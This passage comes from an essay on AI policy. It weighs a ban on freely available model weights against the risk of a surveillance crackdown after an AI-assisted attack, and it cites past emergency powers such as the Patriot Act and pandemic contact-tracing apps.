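Suppose the ban lowers the chance of a crackdown by 20 percentage points, lasts ten years and does one-twentieth as much harm per year as the crackdown would. The ban then does less expected harm overall if the crackdown would last more than two and a half years. If the ban did one-fifth as much harm per year, the crackdown would have to last more than ten years. These values are invented too, and the formula leaves out the people an attack would kill.

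The probability of a crackdown if weights stay freely available (p₀) depends mostly on how dangerous the models are. If the next few generations help attackers only slightly, a crackdown is unlikely even without a ban, so the ban would reduce privacy for no benefit. Evidence of how much the models help attackers should come from capability tests.

The difference between p₀ and p₁ depends on how long the ban keeps a dangerous model from the public. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's drafters assume, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about 4.2 years and $10,000 in about 8.4. A global ban might therefore delay public access by several years. A ban by one country delays it only until a foreign developer catches up, perhaps a few months, and a leak ends the delay at once. The delay is much more valuable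 if governments use it to improve DNA screening and vaccines.

D is the least predictable quantity, because governments often keep emergency powers. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The National Security Agency later relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress stopped this only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. A federal oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. France declared a state of emergency in November 2015 and ended it two years later, but first wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

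Governments gave up some pandemic measures more readily. The contact-tracing app for England and Wales kept its records of encounters on users' phones, so there was no central list for the police to request, and the government closed the app in April 2023. Singapore had promised to use its app's data only for contact tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could get it for criminal investigations. A legislature preparing for an AI-assisted attack could decide in advance which data an emergency system may collect, and set a date on which the emergency powers expire unless lawmakers vote to renew them.
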